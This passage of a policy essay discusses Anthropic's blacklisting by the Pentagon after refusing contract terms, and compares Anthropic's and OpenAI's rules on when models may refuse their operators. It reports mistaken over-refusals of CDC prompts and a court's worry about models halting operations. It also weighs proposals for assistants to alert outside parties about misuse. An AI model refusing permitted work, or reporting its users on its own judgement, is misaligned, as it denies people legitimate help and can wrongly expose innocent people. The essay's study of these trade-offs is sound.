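Forethought's claim that a government can't alter a supplier's terms by itself held up in the narrow sense that Anthropic never signed. But the department could switch suppliers, and Hegseth told the company that others had never raised such concerns. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of the move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The two limits therefore remain in Anthropic's terms but no longer restrict much of what the department does.

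The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Support from competitors' employees was more solidarity than a pessimist would have expected. The lawsuits may restrict how harshly a government can punish a company for refusing, but they can't make the government accept the company's limits.

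After this punishment, other suppliers that have to choose between a limit and a contract will know roughly what the limit could cost them. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A limit like this probably survives only if competitors insist on it too, or if legislators make it law. Anthropic's refusal did at least make the disagreement public. If the company had quietly agreed, few people outside the negotiations might have known that the limits had gone.

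### Models that refuse their own operators

If the people who could object don't, the model itself might still refuse to help. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage from the company's constitution, which compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

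Yet Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also tells Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model might have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to find and correct them. The two instructions are compatible because Claude can refuse to take part in something without resisting control. It could decline to profile the minister's protesters, but it should not try to prevent properly authorised people from stopping or correcting it.

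A refusal of this kind can obstruct an administrator who controls only the standing instructions, but it does much less to stop an executive who controls training and can order a helpful-only version. Anthropic writes that its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

An executive might also change the constitution. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the constitution who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them, though he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend. Lawfare makes the broader complaint that treating Claude as a good person hides the power of the company that builds and configures it. The model's refusals need the same protection as any other constraint, because an executive who can rewrite the constitution and order the retraining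 alone can remove them.

OpenAI gives its models less independence. *Our approach to the Model Spec* discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

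In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to use more judgement. It writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

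The two approaches may agree when an order is plainly illegal, but they are more likely to diverge once the minister has signed the regulation. Anthropic's text encourages the model to consider whether a use of power is legitimate, which a signature doesn't settle. A model that follows OpenAI's approach isn't supposed to refuse merely on its own view of the public good, so to refuse the profiling it would need a rule higher in the chain of command that forbids it. This makes the model more predictable, and probably also easier for a government that writes the law to direct.

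#### Authority without accountability

Many people object to giving a model this role because it moves a decision from people who answer for it to a system that may be wrong. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who can exercise judgement. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* replies that society trusts professionals because it can hold them to account, whereas Claude has no licence to lose and no liability, and no institution bears the consequences of its mistakes. Every copy of the model can also make the same mistake at once.

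In 2025 the commercial version of Claude mistakenly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Mistaken refusals could do far more harm in war. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The judges also cited refusals at one agency, apparently the same ones, as evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, so a model that refuses too often can strengthen its opponents' case for one that never refuses.

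When an AI assistant refuses an order, less authority passes to the assistant than it might seem. If it won't profile protesters for a minister, the minister can still ask a civil servant, who will have to answer for agreeing. Obedience also shifts authority, from the officials who might have refused to the person giving the orders.

I find this persuasive only where somebody else can do the work and a delay does little harm. Refusing to compile political profiles meets both conditions, but refusing in the middle of an air defence operation meets neither, so there it would be safer to settle the limits before anyone deploys the model. The agency could write a short list of requests its assistant must always refuse, and send each refusal to a named person outside the minister's control, who can overrule it but must sign the decision to do so.

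#### Models that alert others

Forethought goes further and wants AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An alert can do more than a refusal because the minister can't undo it by asking somebody else, but a mistaken alert can also do more damage.

Suppose the agency's assistant handles 500,000 requests a year, ten of which are serious misuse. If it reports 80 per cent of those and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the rest, it will send eight true alerts and 50 false ones. An auditor can investigate 58 alerts a year privately. If the assistant sent them to the police or a newspaper, 50 innocent people might come under suspicion. The assistant also has only part of the context, and somebody who wanted to ruin a colleague could give it forged documents.

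The recipient therefore has to be someone who can check an alert discreetly and whom the accused can't dismiss. In the minister's case, the internal auditor isn't safe from dismissal, because the minister appoints the board the auditor reports to. The agency could send a copy of every alert to the national audit office and require a split key to change the list of recipients. If the minister's allies also control the audit office, the alert won't stop the misuse for now, but a later court or government could still use it as evidence.
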